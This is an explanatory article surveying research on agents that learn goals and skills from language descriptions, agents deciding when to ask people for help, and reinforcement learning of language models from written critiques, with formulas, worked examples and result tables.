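Word swapping did about as well as the perfect list, even though more than half of the goals it produced were impossible. When the agents practised only half of the word-swapped goals, they also improved on similar goals they hadn't practised. Too many nonsense goals removed the benefit, probably because the agents had less time to practise goals they could learn from.

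These gains also depended on the policy's architecture. IMAGINE's networks process each object separately with the same weights, so what the agent learns about a lion can carry over to a tree. With a policy network that took in the whole scene at once, success on the test goals was 0.15 with invented goals and 0.17 without. The descriptions were the same for both architectures, but the agent could generalise from them only because its designers had already divided the world into objects with shared features.

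### Growing furniture, and what the partner controls

The word swaps that lead the agent to try watering trees also lead it to try watering lamps. If "grasp red lion" and "grasp red lamp" lead the agent to treat the two nouns as interchangeable, it turns "grow red lion" into "grow red lamp". It then carries food or water to the lamp, and nothing happens.

Colas and colleagues consider this exploration, since an agent that has seen animals grow can reasonably try to grow a door until it learns that doors don't grow. They measured how often agents brought supplies to furniture or to other supplies, and agents that invented goals did so more often than those that didn't. Agents given only the achievable test goals showed no such increase. Inventing goals therefore led agents to explore beyond what the partner had described, which produced both useful discoveries and wasted trips.

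The partner has no good way to correct this. It only describes what has happened, so it cannot tell the agent that furniture does not grow. Its silence doesn't help either, because the agent stores no label for a sentence the partner has never used, such as "grow red lamp". The partner even helps the agent try by adding a supply to the scene for any goal that begins with "grow".

The partner influences the agent mainly in three ways. First, what it describes determines which goals the agent can have. This includes the goals the agent invents, because it builds them from the partner's words. If the partner never mentioned growth, the agent would have no goals about growing things. Second, what the partner mentions and leaves out determines what the agent counts as success. Third, the partner arranges the scene so that the agent can practise its chosen goals, which requires no words. The partner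 can do all this without being there constantly, since agents still learned when it was present for a tenth of the episodes.

Although IMAGINE is highly steerable, the partner has very little control over what the agent does next. The agent picks at random from its known goals, so describing cats a hundred times does not make it choose goals about cats more often. The partner also cannot set priorities, forbid or remove a goal, or change the goal the agent is pursuing.

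### Learning skills before words

A designer can also keep language out of skill learning. In *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020) did this with DECSTR, an agent that moves three coloured blocks with a simulated robot arm. They were partly interested in infants, who act on goals before they can speak.

DECSTR describes the blocks with nine yes-or-no facts. Three record whether each pair of blocks is close together, and six record whether one block is above another. Only 35 combinations of these facts are physically possible, including stacks and pyramids. Each combination is a goal, and the agent rewards itself when the blocks match it. The agent needs no learned reward function because its designers built in the meanings of "close" and "above".

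The agent explores, notes each combination it comes across and practises reaching it again. It sorts the combinations into five groups by when it discovered them, since easier arrangements tend to turn up earlier. It then gives each group $i$ a weight,

$$w_i = (1 - C_i)\,|LP_i|,$$

and chooses groups in proportion to their weights. Here $C_i$ is its recent success rate on the group and $LP_i$, its learning progress, is how much that rate has changed. Take an invented example with two groups. A group with a success rate of 0.3 that has recently risen by 0.2 has a weight of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A nearly mastered group, with a success rate of 0.95 and a change of 0.01, has a weight of 0.0005. Almost all the practice goes to the first group. Because the formula uses the size of the change, the agent also returns to skills it is starting to forget.

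DECSTR mastered all 35 combinations. During this phase the partner, again a program, provided no language. Once the agent had explored for a while, the partner sometimes started episodes with blocks already stacked or with a block in the gripper. Agents without this help did significantly worse.

The agent encounters language only after it has these skills. It moves the blocks, and the partner describes one change with one of 102 sentences, such as "get red above green". A second network learns from 5,000 such examples to generate final arrangements that fit a sentence, given the starting arrangement. To follow an instruction, the agent generates a suitable arrangement and builds it with its existing skills.

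Akakzia and colleagues compared DECSTR with an agent that learned to act directly from the same 102 sentences. This baseline resembled IMAGINE, except that it had a perfect reward function and did not invent goals.

| Test | DECSTR | Direct from language |
|---|---|---|
| Single instruction, first attempt | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Single instruction, up to five attempts | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Instructions completed in a row | 14.9 | 3.0 |
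| Different arrangements in 50 repeats of an instruction | 17.1 | 4.2 |

The last row covers only instructions that the direct agent could carry out. That agent could move blocks together or apart but never learned to stack them, so extra attempts didn't help. When DECSTR failed, it could generate another arrangement that satisfied the same sentence. It could also combine instructions by combining their sets of arrangements. "And" keeps the arrangements that satisfy both sentences, and "not" removes those that satisfy the negated sentence. DECSTR followed such combinations 74% of the time on the first attempt and 94% within five.

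Some of DECSTR's advantage may come from more training. It took about 1.2 million episodes to reach 95% success on its arrangements, while the paper gives 14,000 training episodes for the direct agent. The choice of the nine facts also matters. A version of DECSTR that used target coordinates instead learned to build the arrangements in only about 700,000 episodes, but its language network could not handle new sentences at all.

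Because DECSTR finishes learning its skills before the partner speaks, the partner cannot influence which skills it learns. The partner's sentences only teach it which words match which existing skills. If a partner wants the red block to the left of the green one, no description can make that a goal, because none of the nine facts covers left and right. An engineer would have to add a new fact and train the skills again. The partner can select a goal in DECSTR but not in IMAGINE, where the partner's words instead determine the list of goals.

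### Learning from descriptions alone

Both agents practise with rewards they compute themselves. Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Learning from Activity Description*, asked whether an agent could learn from descriptions with no reward at all. Their agent receives a request, such as "go to the kitchen". If it ends up in the bedroom instead, a teacher describes what it did as "go to the bedroom". The agent then trains on its path as a correct way to carry out the teacher's description. After enough mistakes, it has learned what many sentences mean, perhaps including the original request.

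Here $e$ is what the agent did, $d$ is a sentence and $s$ is the starting point. The agent needs to know which actions would fulfil a request, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(e \mid s, d) \propto P(e \mid s)\,P(d \mid e).$$

The teacher's descriptions supply the last term. The other term, $P(e \mid s)$, measures how common each course of action is among the tasks people ask for. The agent has to estimate it because if most requests involve the kitchen, descriptions of trips to the garage are of little use. The agent starts with a rough model of sensible behaviour and relies increasingly on its own policy as that policy improves.

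This method avoids IMAGINE's problem with silence because the agent trains only on what the teacher says. If the teacher omits something, the agent misses a chance to learn but doesn't learn anything false. Ambiguous descriptions can still mislead it. In one task, the agent edits words by writing short pattern-matching rules. If its rule changes "embolden" to "emboldec", the teacher could truthfully say either "replace all n with c" or "replace the last letter with c". To reduce this ambiguity, Nguyen and colleagues had the simulated teacher look at several edited words before describing the rule.

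They tested the method on this task and on navigation in realistic images of houses, and compared it with learning from demonstrations and from a numerical reward at the end of each attempt. The teachers were programs trained on sentences that people had written.

| Feedback | Navigation, test success | Word editing, test success |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 32.0% | 93.0% |
| Descriptions | 31.9% | 89.0% |
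| Best numerical reward | 20.5% | 0.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues make the comparison with scalar feedback that the IMAGINE experiments lack, and the agent that learned from descriptions clearly did better. But that agent also had its rough model of sensible behaviour to guide exploration, and without it the agent learned almost nothing. They describe no such help for the agents trained on rewards, so the descriptions may not account for the whole gap. The agent also needed about 406,000 descriptions to reach 30% success in navigation, compared with 45,000 demonstrations. At ten seconds per description, a person would need more than 1,100 hours, which helps explain why so many of these partners are simulated.

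Nguyen and colleagues also proved that a version of their method converges when each task takes a single step. After $t$ rounds of training, the error in the estimate of $P(e \mid s)$, averaged over the rounds, is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln |A|}{t}}.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of possible actions and $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how well the descriptions distinguish between them. The number of actions has little effect, since going from a thousand to a million only doubles the logarithm. The guarantee depends much more on the quality of the descriptions. If the teacher describes two different actions in the same way, $\sigma_{\min}$ can fall to zero, and then there is no guarantee. The proof assumes a perfectly consistent teacher and perfect training in every round, and it does not cover how many descriptions each round requires.

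Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024) studied that question in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*. They score each response by the probability that the teacher would have described it with the original instruction. Their first result is discouraging. For any learning method, there is some world in which, with $K$ possible responses and $T$ attempts, the agent's regret has a reasonable chance of reaching at least $\sqrt{KT}/8$.

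The proof uses a world with only two descriptions, A and B. For every response except one, the teacher gives each description half the time. It describes the remaining response as A slightly more often, with probability $1/2 + \sqrt{K/T}$. Finding that response is like finding one biased coin among $K$ coins. Detecting a bias of size $\epsilon$ takes roughly $1/\epsilon^2$ tosses, which here is $T/K$ per coin, so testing all $K$ coins takes roughly all $T$ attempts. The agent loses around $\sqrt{K/T}$ each time it is asked for A and picks the wrong response, and these losses add up to a total on the order of $\sqrt{KT}$.

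For an agent that acts over many steps, $K$ is enormous. Eight actions and ten steps already give more than a billion possible responses. This does not contradict the earlier proof, because its assumption about distinguishable actions excludes such cases.

Misra and colleagues show that learning becomes manageable if descriptions depend on only a few features of what the agent did. They assume that the probability of a description $x$, given a response $y$, is $f(x)^\top g(y, s)$, where $f$ and $g$ each return a list of $d$ numbers. In Playground, $g$ might record which object the gripper holds and whether anything has grown. What the agent learns about one response then applies to every response with similar features. Their algorithm, LORIL, chooses the response that scores highest on estimated match plus a bonus for rarely seen features. Its regret still grows with $\sqrt{T}$, but depends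 on $d$ instead of $K$. In two small experiments, one of which broke the assumption about features, its regret was 12.3% and 4.8% lower than the next best method's.

LORIL's guarantee requires the agent to know the features $g$ in advance, and Misra and colleagues say the problem is much harder without them. IMAGINE also received its objects ready-made, and DECSTR received its nine facts. Descriptions are an efficient way to teach an agent that already represents the world in roughly the same terms as its partner.

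### Language models in the partner's place

IMAGINE's partner could produce only descriptions that its grammar allowed. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) replaces that partner with ChatGPT in an agent called LMA3, which acts through text commands in a simulated kitchen. After each episode, the language model describes up to ten things the agent achieved. It also proposes new goals, breaks each one into two to four steps the agent already knows, and judges whether the agent has reached the goal. Goals can be as varied as "slice a yellow potato" or "hide an object", and nobody writes a list of them or a reward function.

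The researchers call the language model a crude stand-in for human interests and common sense, and use it because their agents learn too slowly for people to teach them in real time. A person can still influence the agent through the examples in the model's prompt. One variant replaced eleven simple examples with more elaborate ones, such as using the oven for the second time, to encourage more abstract and creative descriptions. A person can thus affect thousands of descriptions by writing a few sentences, but what counts as success in each case depends on the model's judgement rather than the person's.

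Later work addressed the problem of the furniture. An agent with a huge list of goals needs some way to avoid the impossible ones, and the IMAGINE researchers had suggested tracking learning progress. DECSTR did this by sorting its goals into groups, but grouping works poorly when there are thousands of sentences whose difficulty nobody knows. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, used a language model to predict the agent's chance of success on any goal from its wording. The predicted progress on a goal $g$ is

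$$|C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g)|,$$

the difference between the current prediction and an earlier one. An impossible goal stays near zero and a mastered one stays near one, so neither shows progress, and the agent mostly practises the goals in between. Because the predictor works from the wording, success in growing one plant also raises its estimate for similar goals.

MAGELLAN was tested in a text version of Playground, with a small language model as the agent and 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible. Over eight seeds, it was the only method to reach 90% success on every type of goal without experts sorting the goals beforehand. An agent that had the expert sorting learned faster still. MAGELLAN makes an agent better at choosing among goals stated in language, but it involves no partner, since the environment supplied the goals and checked whether the agent had reached them.

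Several newer systems give language models more of the planning. In *HERAKLES* (2025), a language model chooses which skill to use, a small network carries it out, and MAGELLAN guides the choice of goals. In *SCALAR* (2026), a language model specifies each skill, including what must be true before it starts and after it ends, and the agent then learns to perform it through RL. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model reasons about which goals, expressed in words, an agent should practise in Craftax, a survival game. The agent receives each goal through a fixed language encoder but still has to learn from experience what the words mean in the game.

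A language model could also choose the goals and pursue them itself. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) tested this with an agent built on an existing model, without training it for the purpose. The agent tended to repeat tasks, struggled to decide what to remember and was sensitive to how its prompt was worded. Someone steering such an agent through its prompt may therefore alter its goals unintentionally with a small change in wording.

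## Deciding when and how often to intervene

Unlike a language model, a person can't comment on every episode of an agent's training, so anyone who wants people involved has to decide which episodes they should spend their time on. In the Help Me Explore experiments, a partner that led two of every thousand episodes was enough to get an agent to build tall stacks of blocks, which it never discovered alone.

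### Proposing the next goal

The agent in these experiments, GANGSTR, controls a simulated robot arm with five blocks in front of it. Like DECSTR, it describes the blocks with yes-or-no facts about which are close together and which are above others. Five blocks make ten pairs with three facts each, which gives 30 facts and about a billion combinations. Only about 70,000 of these combinations are physically possible, and each of those is a goal.

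When GANGSTR practises alone, it picks goals from the block arrangements it has already seen. It therefore cannot aim for a stack of four until it has built one by accident, which almost never happens. Akakzia and colleagues gave their simulated partner a map of the possible arrangements, in which two arrangements are neighbours if moving one block turns one into the other. The partner also keeps a list of everything the agent has discovered.

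1. The partner proposes an arrangement at the edge of what the agent knows, such as a stack of three. The agent has discovered it, but has not discovered all its neighbours.
2. If the agent builds it, the partner proposes an undiscovered neighbour, such as a stack of four.
3. If the agent fails to build the new arrangement, it stores both goals as a pair.

In all other episodes, the agent acts without the partner. Half the time it picks an arrangement it has discovered, and half the time it takes a stored pair of goals and attempts them in order, as it would with the partner there.

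GANGSTR can also plan. It keeps its own map of the arrangements it has seen, with an estimate $p$ of how often it succeeds at each single-block move. The estimate starts at 0.5, and after each attempt the agent updates it by

$$p \leftarrow p + 0.01\,(x - p),$$

where $x$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. To estimate its chance of completing a series of moves, it multiplies their success rates. With invented figures, three moves at 0.9 each give 0.73, while a two-move shortcut at 0.9 and 0.6 gives 0.54. In tests the agent would take the longer route.

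### How little help was enough

Akakzia and colleagues varied the share of partner-led episodes from 0% to 100%, with five random seeds per setting. They tested the agents on 11 classes of arrangement, including stacks of up to five blocks and a pyramid next to a stack of two.

Every group with a partner beat the agents that learned alone by more than 30% in overall success rate, even when the partner led only 0.1% of episodes. When the partner led 0.2% of episodes, the agents mastered all the tested classes. Agents learned faster when the partner led 5% or 20% of episodes than when it led every episode.

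The partner helped agents discover stacks of four or five, which they never found on their own. Agents did occasionally produce two separate stacks of two without help, but they could not reliably rebuild them until the partner began to propose them, each time starting with an easier arrangement.

Rehearsal mattered most when the partner was rarely present. Agents without rehearsal struggled when they had a partner in 0.2% of episodes, but succeeded, though more slowly, when they had one in 20%. Agents with both a partner and rehearsal discovered new arrangements so quickly that the partner had nothing left to propose after about 30% of training.

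The researchers also tested whether a better way of choosing goals could replace the partner. One method sorted the arrangements the agent had discovered into the 11 test classes and favoured classes where the agent was making progress. The agent did better than with random choice but never mastered all 11. Another method favoured goals whose difficulty the agent was unsure about, and did no better than random choice. Both methods choose only among arrangements the agent has already discovered, so neither can set a stack of five as a goal for an agent that has never built one.

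An agent that rarely had a partner also relied on its ability to plan. When it had a partner in 0.2% of episodes, it scored more than 45% lower without its map.

The partner proposed goals in symbols rather than words, so we can conclude little about language from these results. The partner also knew the whole space of goals, which nobody could list for a real kitchen. The figure of 0.2% counts only the episodes that the partner led, but to choose its proposals, the partner had to know what the agent had discovered in all the other episodes. Software can easily keep a list of those discoveries, but a person without one would have to watch the episodes. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues) raises this objection to earlier teaching methods, which assume that the teacher constantly monitors the student.

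### Help at the start or throughout

A fixed amount of help can also be more useful at some moments than at others. Torrey and Taylor found this in *Teaching on a Budget*, where they limited how often a teacher program could suggest actions to a student program learning to play Pac-Man and to solve a simple driving task.

Colas and colleagues tested timing with IMAGINE, whose partner describes what the agent has done. The partner either had a 10% chance of being present in each episode or was present for only the first 10% of episodes. They compared both schedules with agents that had the partner all the time but did not invent their own goals. Agents with occasional visits did about as well as this baseline on goals the partner had never described, while agents that got all their descriptions at the start did significantly better. They compare this to children, who need less attention as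 they grow up.

The experiment used five seeds, and the published significance tests compare each schedule with the baseline, not with the other schedule, so the advantage of early help is not firmly established. It is plausible for this agent, because early descriptions give it more time to practise with the goals and the reward function it learns from them.

Help Me Explore could not concentrate its help in the same way, because the partner could propose a stack of five only after the agent had managed a stack of four. Descriptions of what words mean can come early, but challenges at the edge of an agent's ability have to be spread out over training.

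A partner that leaves early also never sees the results of its teaching. IMAGINE agents, for example, start carrying water to lamps only once they invent goals, so a partner that left before then would not see this behavior.

### Training a model to ask

If the learner asks for help when it needs it, nobody has to watch it all the time. Akakzia and colleagues suggest this as a next step for GANGSTR. Most recent work uses language models, which tend to guess instead of asking when a request is unclear.

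In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained models at Google DeepMind to seek and use feedback. Psychologists use the term social meta-learning for the way children learn how to learn from other people. In the artificial version, a student model tries to solve a maths problem in conversation with a teacher model that gives hints. The teacher can be a copy of the student because it also sees the correct answer or the results of running the student's code.

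Each training conversation lasts up to four turns. The student earns a reward if it reaches a correct solution, and the reward is worth 30% less for every extra turn it takes. The student attempts each problem in eight separate conversations, and the training algorithm scores conversation $k$ by

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_k$ is its reward. Suppose two of the eight succeed with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successes score about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. Training makes everything the student wrote in the successful conversations more likely, including any questions that it asked along the way.

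This rewards questions only indirectly, and each question uses up a turn, which may be why the model was slow to discover that asking helps. Cook and colleagues therefore added a preliminary stage called Q-priming. They replaced the student's wrong answers with questions 75% of the time on the first turn, 56% on the second and less often after that. To make the questions useful, they let the student see the teacher's private information while writing them. The student then learned to imitate these conversations before the main training.

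They tested the result on problems that a simulated user revealed one piece at a time. The scores below are for maths, with the fairly small Gemma 3 12B model as the student.

| Training | Whole problem given at once | Problem given in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| RL on single answers | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| RL on conversations | 94.1 | 69.9 |

RL on conversations narrowed the gap between the two formats from 29.3 points to 24.2, even though every training problem was stated in full at the start. Students trained on four turns also kept improving over ten turns, and training on maths helped them use feedback on code. With Q-priming, the model was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question and made far fewer premature attempts.

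In this test, however, the simulated user revealed the next piece on every turn, whether or not the model asked for it. A model could score well just by waiting, so a high score is not evidence that it asked good questions.

### When a question is worth asking

Decision theory gives a standard answer to when an agent should ask. A question is worth the improvement its answer is expected to bring:

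$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h].$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ the question, $o$ the person's answer, $y$ what the agent finally does and $U$ how much the person values it. Suppose someone tells the gripper to "water the red one" and there are two red plants. The gripper assigns a 60% probability to the tree. If the right plant is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, guessing is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 1, so $V$ is 0.4. The gripper should ask if the burden of interrupting the person is less than 0.4.

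In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a training method for an image-generating assistant. A program removed some details from a full description of a picture and rewrote the rest as a short request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant's reward was the share of missing details it recovered. With one question per missing detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Training made no significant difference when the assistant could not ask anything, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

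The researchers then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people tried to recreate pictures with the trained and untrained assistants. The trained assistant produced closer matches after an average of 2.81 answers, compared with 4.90 for the untrained one, and rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534. But its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so counting only the questions understates the effort. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) addresses a related problem in coding assistants by capping the average number of questions during training. It counts each question in a message separately, so an agent can't stay under the cap by bundling them.

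In the study with people, the assistant asked a question every turn until the person decided to stop. When the assistant made that decision in simulation, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details.

Models without special training are often poor judges of when to ask. In the dialogues of *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), where the user may mean one of several objects, an untrained model that could ask questions was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a model that never asked. Most of the untrained model's questions were offers of further help, such as adding something to the shopping cart. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) raised the stated penalty for a question from 1 to 10, where the best policy stops asking at a little over 5. None of the six models adjusted to the penalty. One asked in every episode, and another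 asked in 11% to 89% of them, depending on how the prompt was worded. A person who tells such a model that their time is valuable therefore cannot count on fewer interruptions.

The value of an answer also changes as the agent works. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents tasks with some information missing, then supplied it at fixed points as they worked. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

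| Information arrived after | Goal missing, tool-use tasks | Input missing, tool-use tasks | Goal missing, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal late was no better than never learning it, because the agent had already done the wrong work. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should check goals within their first few actions. This is sensible, but the code-repair column shows that a late answer can still help.

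Three models also decided for themselves whether to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the models asked, their first question came on average 43% to 50% of the way through. These models are now out of date, and the office tasks were so difficult that even early information about the goal made no reliable difference. The sessions show that the models asked late, but not how much this hurt their performance.

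### Asking someone who is busy

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested letting the learner decide when to ask for help, with 20 people and a real four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area. Each person supervised the robot while also checking the objects it had detected. Using a model learned from past missions, the robot tended to ask when it predicted that it would do poorly alone and that help would achieve a lot. They compared this with a fixed rule that raised an alert whenever the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had found no new ground for 10 seconds.

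| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per ten-minute session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

People's trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three conditions. They helped the robot by marking points on a map, so the study is evidence about the timing of help, not about language.

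One person may also supervise several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can look for a missing fact themselves, ask the person, or get on with other parts of the task. Let $p$ be the chance that the fact is in the agent's records and $\alpha$ the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

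$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

If $p$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.5, this falls from 0.25 to 0.17 after one failure and 0.10 after two, so asking soon becomes the better choice. An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask immediately, since it can do that work while it waits. But each question also delays the other agents' questions, so no agent can work out when to ask from its own situation alone. In simulations, a method that accounted for these delays cut total costs by 18% to 31% compared with standard rules.

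An agent that decides when to request help will ask only about problems it can detect. The video-game players who believed a false warning about green blocks had no reason to question it. Similarly, an agent with a mistaken reward function may keep recording successes and never ask for help. The partner should therefore spend some time on checks that the agent did not request.

For an agent like IMAGINE, it makes sense to give many descriptions early, then answer the agent's questions as they come up and occasionally check on it without being asked. Rehearsal helps an agent learn more from each intervention. GANGSTR, for example, could practise a single failed proposal many times without its partner. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) similarly trained a language model to predict its teacher's criticisms without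 seeing the answers the teacher had. The model could then criticise and correct its own work with no teacher present. Both forms of practice also repeat any mistakes the partner or teacher made, so a person with little time should spend some of it checking that the lesson is right.

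## Training language-model agents on written corrections

Language models are good at using corrections within a conversation. If someone asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence and complains, the model usually gets it right on the second try. But its weights have not changed, so it may give the next person a full sentence again. For corrections to have a lasting effect, training has to use them to improve the model's first answers, and ordinary RL often fails to do this.

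### Why better second answers are not enough

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe the problem with two training objectives. A model receives a problem $x_0$ and writes an answer $y_0$. A partner then writes a critique $c_0$. The model reads the problem, its own answer and the critique together, which form a longer prompt $x_1$, and writes a second answer $y_1$. A reward function $R$ scores both answers against the original problem. The multi-turn objective is the expected total reward, which for two attempts is

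$$J_{\text{multi}} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x_0, y_0) + R(x_0, y_1)\big].$$

The single-turn objective counts only the answer that the model gives without help:

$$J_{\text{single}} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x_0, y_0)\big].$$

Suppose a model solves 30% of problems on its first attempt and 50% after a critique, giving it a multi-turn score of 0.8. If training raises the success rate after a critique to 90% without changing the first-attempt rate, the multi-turn score rises to 1.2 while the single-turn score stays at 0.3. The model has become better at using critiques but solves no more problems without them.

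Song and colleagues found this pattern in most of their tests. One test used Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. A model trained with rewards on two-attempt conversations solved 35% of the puzzles on its first attempt, compared with 37% for a model that never saw a critique. A puzzle called Binary Matrix was an exception. Two-attempt training raised first-attempt success on it to 95%, compared with 12.5% for training on single attempts. Ordinary RL can therefore teach a model to apply what it learns from critiques to its first answer, but not reliably.

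A model's second answer can improve without the model using the critique, because a second try can fix a formatting error or succeed by luck. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) therefore compares models that received feedback with models that only tried again. Feedback that models wrote for themselves added little beyond retrying. Feedback from the strongest outside teachers added much more, although improvement depended more on how well the student could use feedback than on which teacher provided it.

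### Training the first answer on the second

The first method Song and colleagues propose is a form of self-distillation, which trains a model to respond without feedback the way it does after seeing feedback.

1. The model answers the problem.
2. The partner writes a critique.
3. The model reads the critique and writes a second answer.
4. Training removes the critique and makes the second answer more likely as a reply to the original problem, or less likely if it was a bad answer.

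The last step needs some justification, because the model wrote $y_1$ in response to one prompt and training changes its response to another. The exact correction is to weight each answer by how likely the model would have been to write it without the critique, relative to how likely it was with the critique:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x_0)}{\pi(y \mid x_1)}, \qquad \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x_1)\,w(y)\,R(x_0, y) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x_0)\,R(x_0, y) = J_{\text{single}}.$$

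After seeing the critique, the model writes each answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x_1)$, which cancels the denominator of the weight $w(y)$. Answers written with the critique can therefore measure how well the model does without it, as long as every answer the model might give without the critique is also possible with it.

These weights cause trouble in practice. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the weight for an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 200 tokens is 5% likelier without the critique, the weight is about 17,000. If each is 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A handful of answers can then dominate the update. Song and colleagues drop the weights and update the model in the direction

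$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_1)}\big[A(y_1)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)\big].$$

The gradient term is the change to the model that makes $y_1$ more likely as a first answer. The advantage $A$ sets the size of that change and reverses it for bad answers. This update no longer maximises $J_{\text{single}}$ exactly, but in the reported experiments it was more stable and gave better results than keeping or capping the weights.

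### When good feedback stops the learning

The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal. The usual baseline is the average reward of a group of answers to the same problem. Cook and colleagues use it in their tutoring conversations, as does GRPO, a standard RL algorithm.

Suppose the model writes eight second answers and each has a 95% chance of being right. The probability that all eight get the same reward is

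$$0.95^8 + 0.05^8 \approx 0.66.$$

In about 66% of groups, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With critiques good enough to make 99% of second answers right, that share rises to 92%. Better critiques therefore lead to less learning, even if the model still fails most problems without them.

Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first answers. If two of the eight first answers were right, the baseline is 0.25, and each correct second answer has an advantage of 0.75. The updates shrink as the first answers improve, when they are less necessary.

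*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) solves the same problem differently, by scoring the first and second answers as one group. If two of eight first answers and all eight second answers are right, the average is 0.625, so the second answers still count as better than average. The paper's model, DITTO, learned to imitate people, such as students who make mistakes in maths, using critiques from a language-model judge. It averaged 0.726 over ten benchmarks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO and 0.533 before training, though GRPO did better on two of the ten. In role-played social situations, GRPO alone made the model worse at keeping its character's secrets, but training with critiques largely prevented this.

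*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) requests feedback only if every attempt at a problem has failed, because a group with some successes and some failures already gives GRPO something to compare. After feedback, the model tries again. If all the new attempts succeed, training compares them with the failures from the previous round.

### Learning to predict the critique

In their second method, Song and colleagues train the model to write the critique that its answer received. They add this to ordinary two-attempt RL by maximising

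$$J_{\text{multi}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h -\log \pi(c_h \mid x_h, y_h)\Big],$$

where $h$ counts the attempts and $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction matters. The second term is large when the model gives a low probability to the critique the partner actually wrote.

Learning to criticise may make a model better at answering because rewards are scarce when a task is hard. A model that solves one problem in a thousand needs about a thousand attempts to get a usable signal from rewards, but it receives a critique on every attempt. Song and colleagues also show that rare rewards can leave large parts of the model's internal representation almost unchanged, and that predicting critiques trains those parts too. Their proof assumes a fixed collection of attempts and a simplified policy, so it applies at best to the early stages of training.

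A model trained this way can later revise its own answers without the partner, like the model that Klissarov and colleagues trained to predict its teacher's criticisms. Song and colleagues let it do so for up to five rounds, and the gains levelled off after the first few. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) tests a purer version of the idea by training a model only to explain its own past experience. The model's later actions improve even though they are not trained directly.

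*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model in the other direction, from feedback to answer. The model learns to produce the answer that a given piece of feedback describes, including bad answers for negative feedback. To get good answers, the researchers then prompt it with praise for an answer it has not yet written. They collect new feedback on the results and repeat the process.

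### How much the words added

The table shows first-attempt scores from Song and colleagues' experiments. A language model scored the stories out of 10, and the other figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Task | Untrained | RL, one attempt | RL, two attempts | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
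| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Story writing | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

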